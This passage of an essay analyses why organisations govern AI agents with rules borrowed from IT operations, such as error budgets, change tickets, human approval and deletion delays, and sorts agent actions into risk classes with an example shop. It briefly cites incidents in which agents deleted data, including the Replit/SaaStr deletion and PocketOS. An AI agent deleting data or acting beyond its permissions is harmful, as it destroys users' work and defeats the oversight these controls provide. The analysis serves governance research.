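In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads an initiative on standards for agents. Telukunta and colleagues report that the initiative identifies three main difficulties: decisions are hard to trace, agents behave unexpectedly when they interact, and people cannot practically supervise agents in real time without help. This list describes problems more than it sets rules, but standards based on it would favor limits and monitoring enforced by software, as in SRE and database administration, over a person approving each step.

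### Three pressures to copy

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organizations in the same field become more alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They described three pressures. Regulators and others with power over an organization impose rules. Organizations that are unsure what to do imitate ones they admire. Members of a profession carry the same training and habits from one employer to the next. All three could explain why companies copy IT operations rules to govern AI agents, but the evidence for each is uneven.

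If regulators were the main cause, companies under stricter rules should have stricter controls on agents that do similar work, and controls should tighten as deadlines approach. The EU's postponement gave companies that kept human review only because of Article 14 less reason to do so after July 24, yet VentureBeat found more support for human review in August. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because many respondents may have had no European business or no high-risk systems.

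Developers don't seem to feel much pressure from new AI rules. When Pan and colleagues asked them about their priorities in building agents, 38% put technical performance (including reliability) first, 17% compliance and 3% governance. Company lawyers might have ranked these differently.

Rules that predate agents may matter more. In five of Pan and colleagues' 20 cases, teams that connected an agent to an existing system had to meet that system's security and compliance requirements, which restricted what the agent could do or where the team could use it. The payment card industry's standard already separates the duties of making and approving a change. A bank whose auditors ask for an approver's name on every change would probably require one for an agent's changes too, even without a new law. Comparing a company's audit requests from before and after it introduced agents could confirm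 this.

Imitation is easy to see in what people publish. CASE and Microsoft's toolkit both borrow Google's error budget. Wharton recommends the senior review that Amazon reportedly introduced, although Amazon denies having the sign-off rule described in those reports. If a company copied a rule that Amazon never adopted, that would be strong evidence of imitation, because the company couldn't have learned from Amazon's results. But a recommendation doesn't show that any company adopted the rule, and nobody appears to have traced a company's rules for agents back to Amazon or Google, for example through the company's design documents or the dates of its policy changes.

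The timing of the VentureBeat results does little to show what caused them. Amazon's reset began in March, but support for unreviewed changes was still at 75% in July. Plumb also rules out as a cause a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, because the survey was done in August.

Professional habit is the most plausible of the three pressures, but also the hardest to test. Pan and colleagues, who interviewed software and machine learning engineers, observe that these teams' preference for simple, controllable methods mirrors traditional software engineering. Google's reliability engineers included the error budget in their agent's risk checks, and people in IT service management debate how to adapt the change ticket. Each group seems to use the tools it already knows.

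But this pattern would also appear if each group had chosen the best tool for its own systems. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could compare companies that use the same agent for the same task but put different departments in charge of it. If the risks are equal but a service desk requires tickets and a platform team requires automated tests, habit is more likely the cause.

Companies can also change their rules because of their own failures, without copying anyone. AWS required peer review after the Kiro incident, Replit separated its databases after the SaaStr deletion, and Railway extended its deletion delay after PocketOS. The reason for a rule is clearest in these cases.

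Failure doesn't always make companies more cautious, however. According to the full title of VentureBeat's July report, companies "burned by a bad eval" are the most likely to remove people from the process. That may be because companies with many agents have more chances to see one fail and more reason to stop reviewing each change. Researchers could check this with a survey that records the number of agents at each company.

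### Different rules for different actions

Many organizations draw on more than one tradition. They sort actions by how much harm a mistake could do and use a different rule for each class.

| Class of action | Usual rule | Closest tradition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and diagnosing faults | Read-only access | Database administration | The agent in Pan and colleagues' study that files bug reports |
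| Writing code in a test copy | Automated checks before production | Continuous deployment | The teams in that study that use sandboxes |
| Low-risk changes to production | No review of each change | ITIL's standard change; continuous deployment | 32% of agent-deploying organizations in VentureBeat's August survey |
| Changes that could affect many customers | A person approves | ITIL | Google's AI Operator in critical operations |
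| Deleting data | A block or a delay, with separate backups | Database administration | Railway's 48-hour delay |

One agent may fall under all five rules during a single task. Suppose an online shop's agent investigates a slow checkout page. It can read the logs freely. It writes a fix in a test copy, where automated tests run. It can turn off a new feature by itself, because the shop approved that action in advance. It has to ask before changing the structure of the orders table, and it has no permission to delete backups.

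Deciding where each action belongs is the difficult part, because a fixed list can't adjust to changing conditions the way Google's risk score does. A smaller company may not have the live data that such a score requires.

This mixture of rules also makes the surveys harder to interpret. The shop in this example lets some production changes through without review, so VentureBeat would count it among the companies that already allow them. It also requires approval for database changes, so a manager thinking of those might say the shop intends to keep human review. Moving a single action from one class to another could change the shop's answer, even if most of its rules stayed the same. It would be more useful to ask companies which rule applies to a restart, a code change and a deletion, and how often the agent does each.
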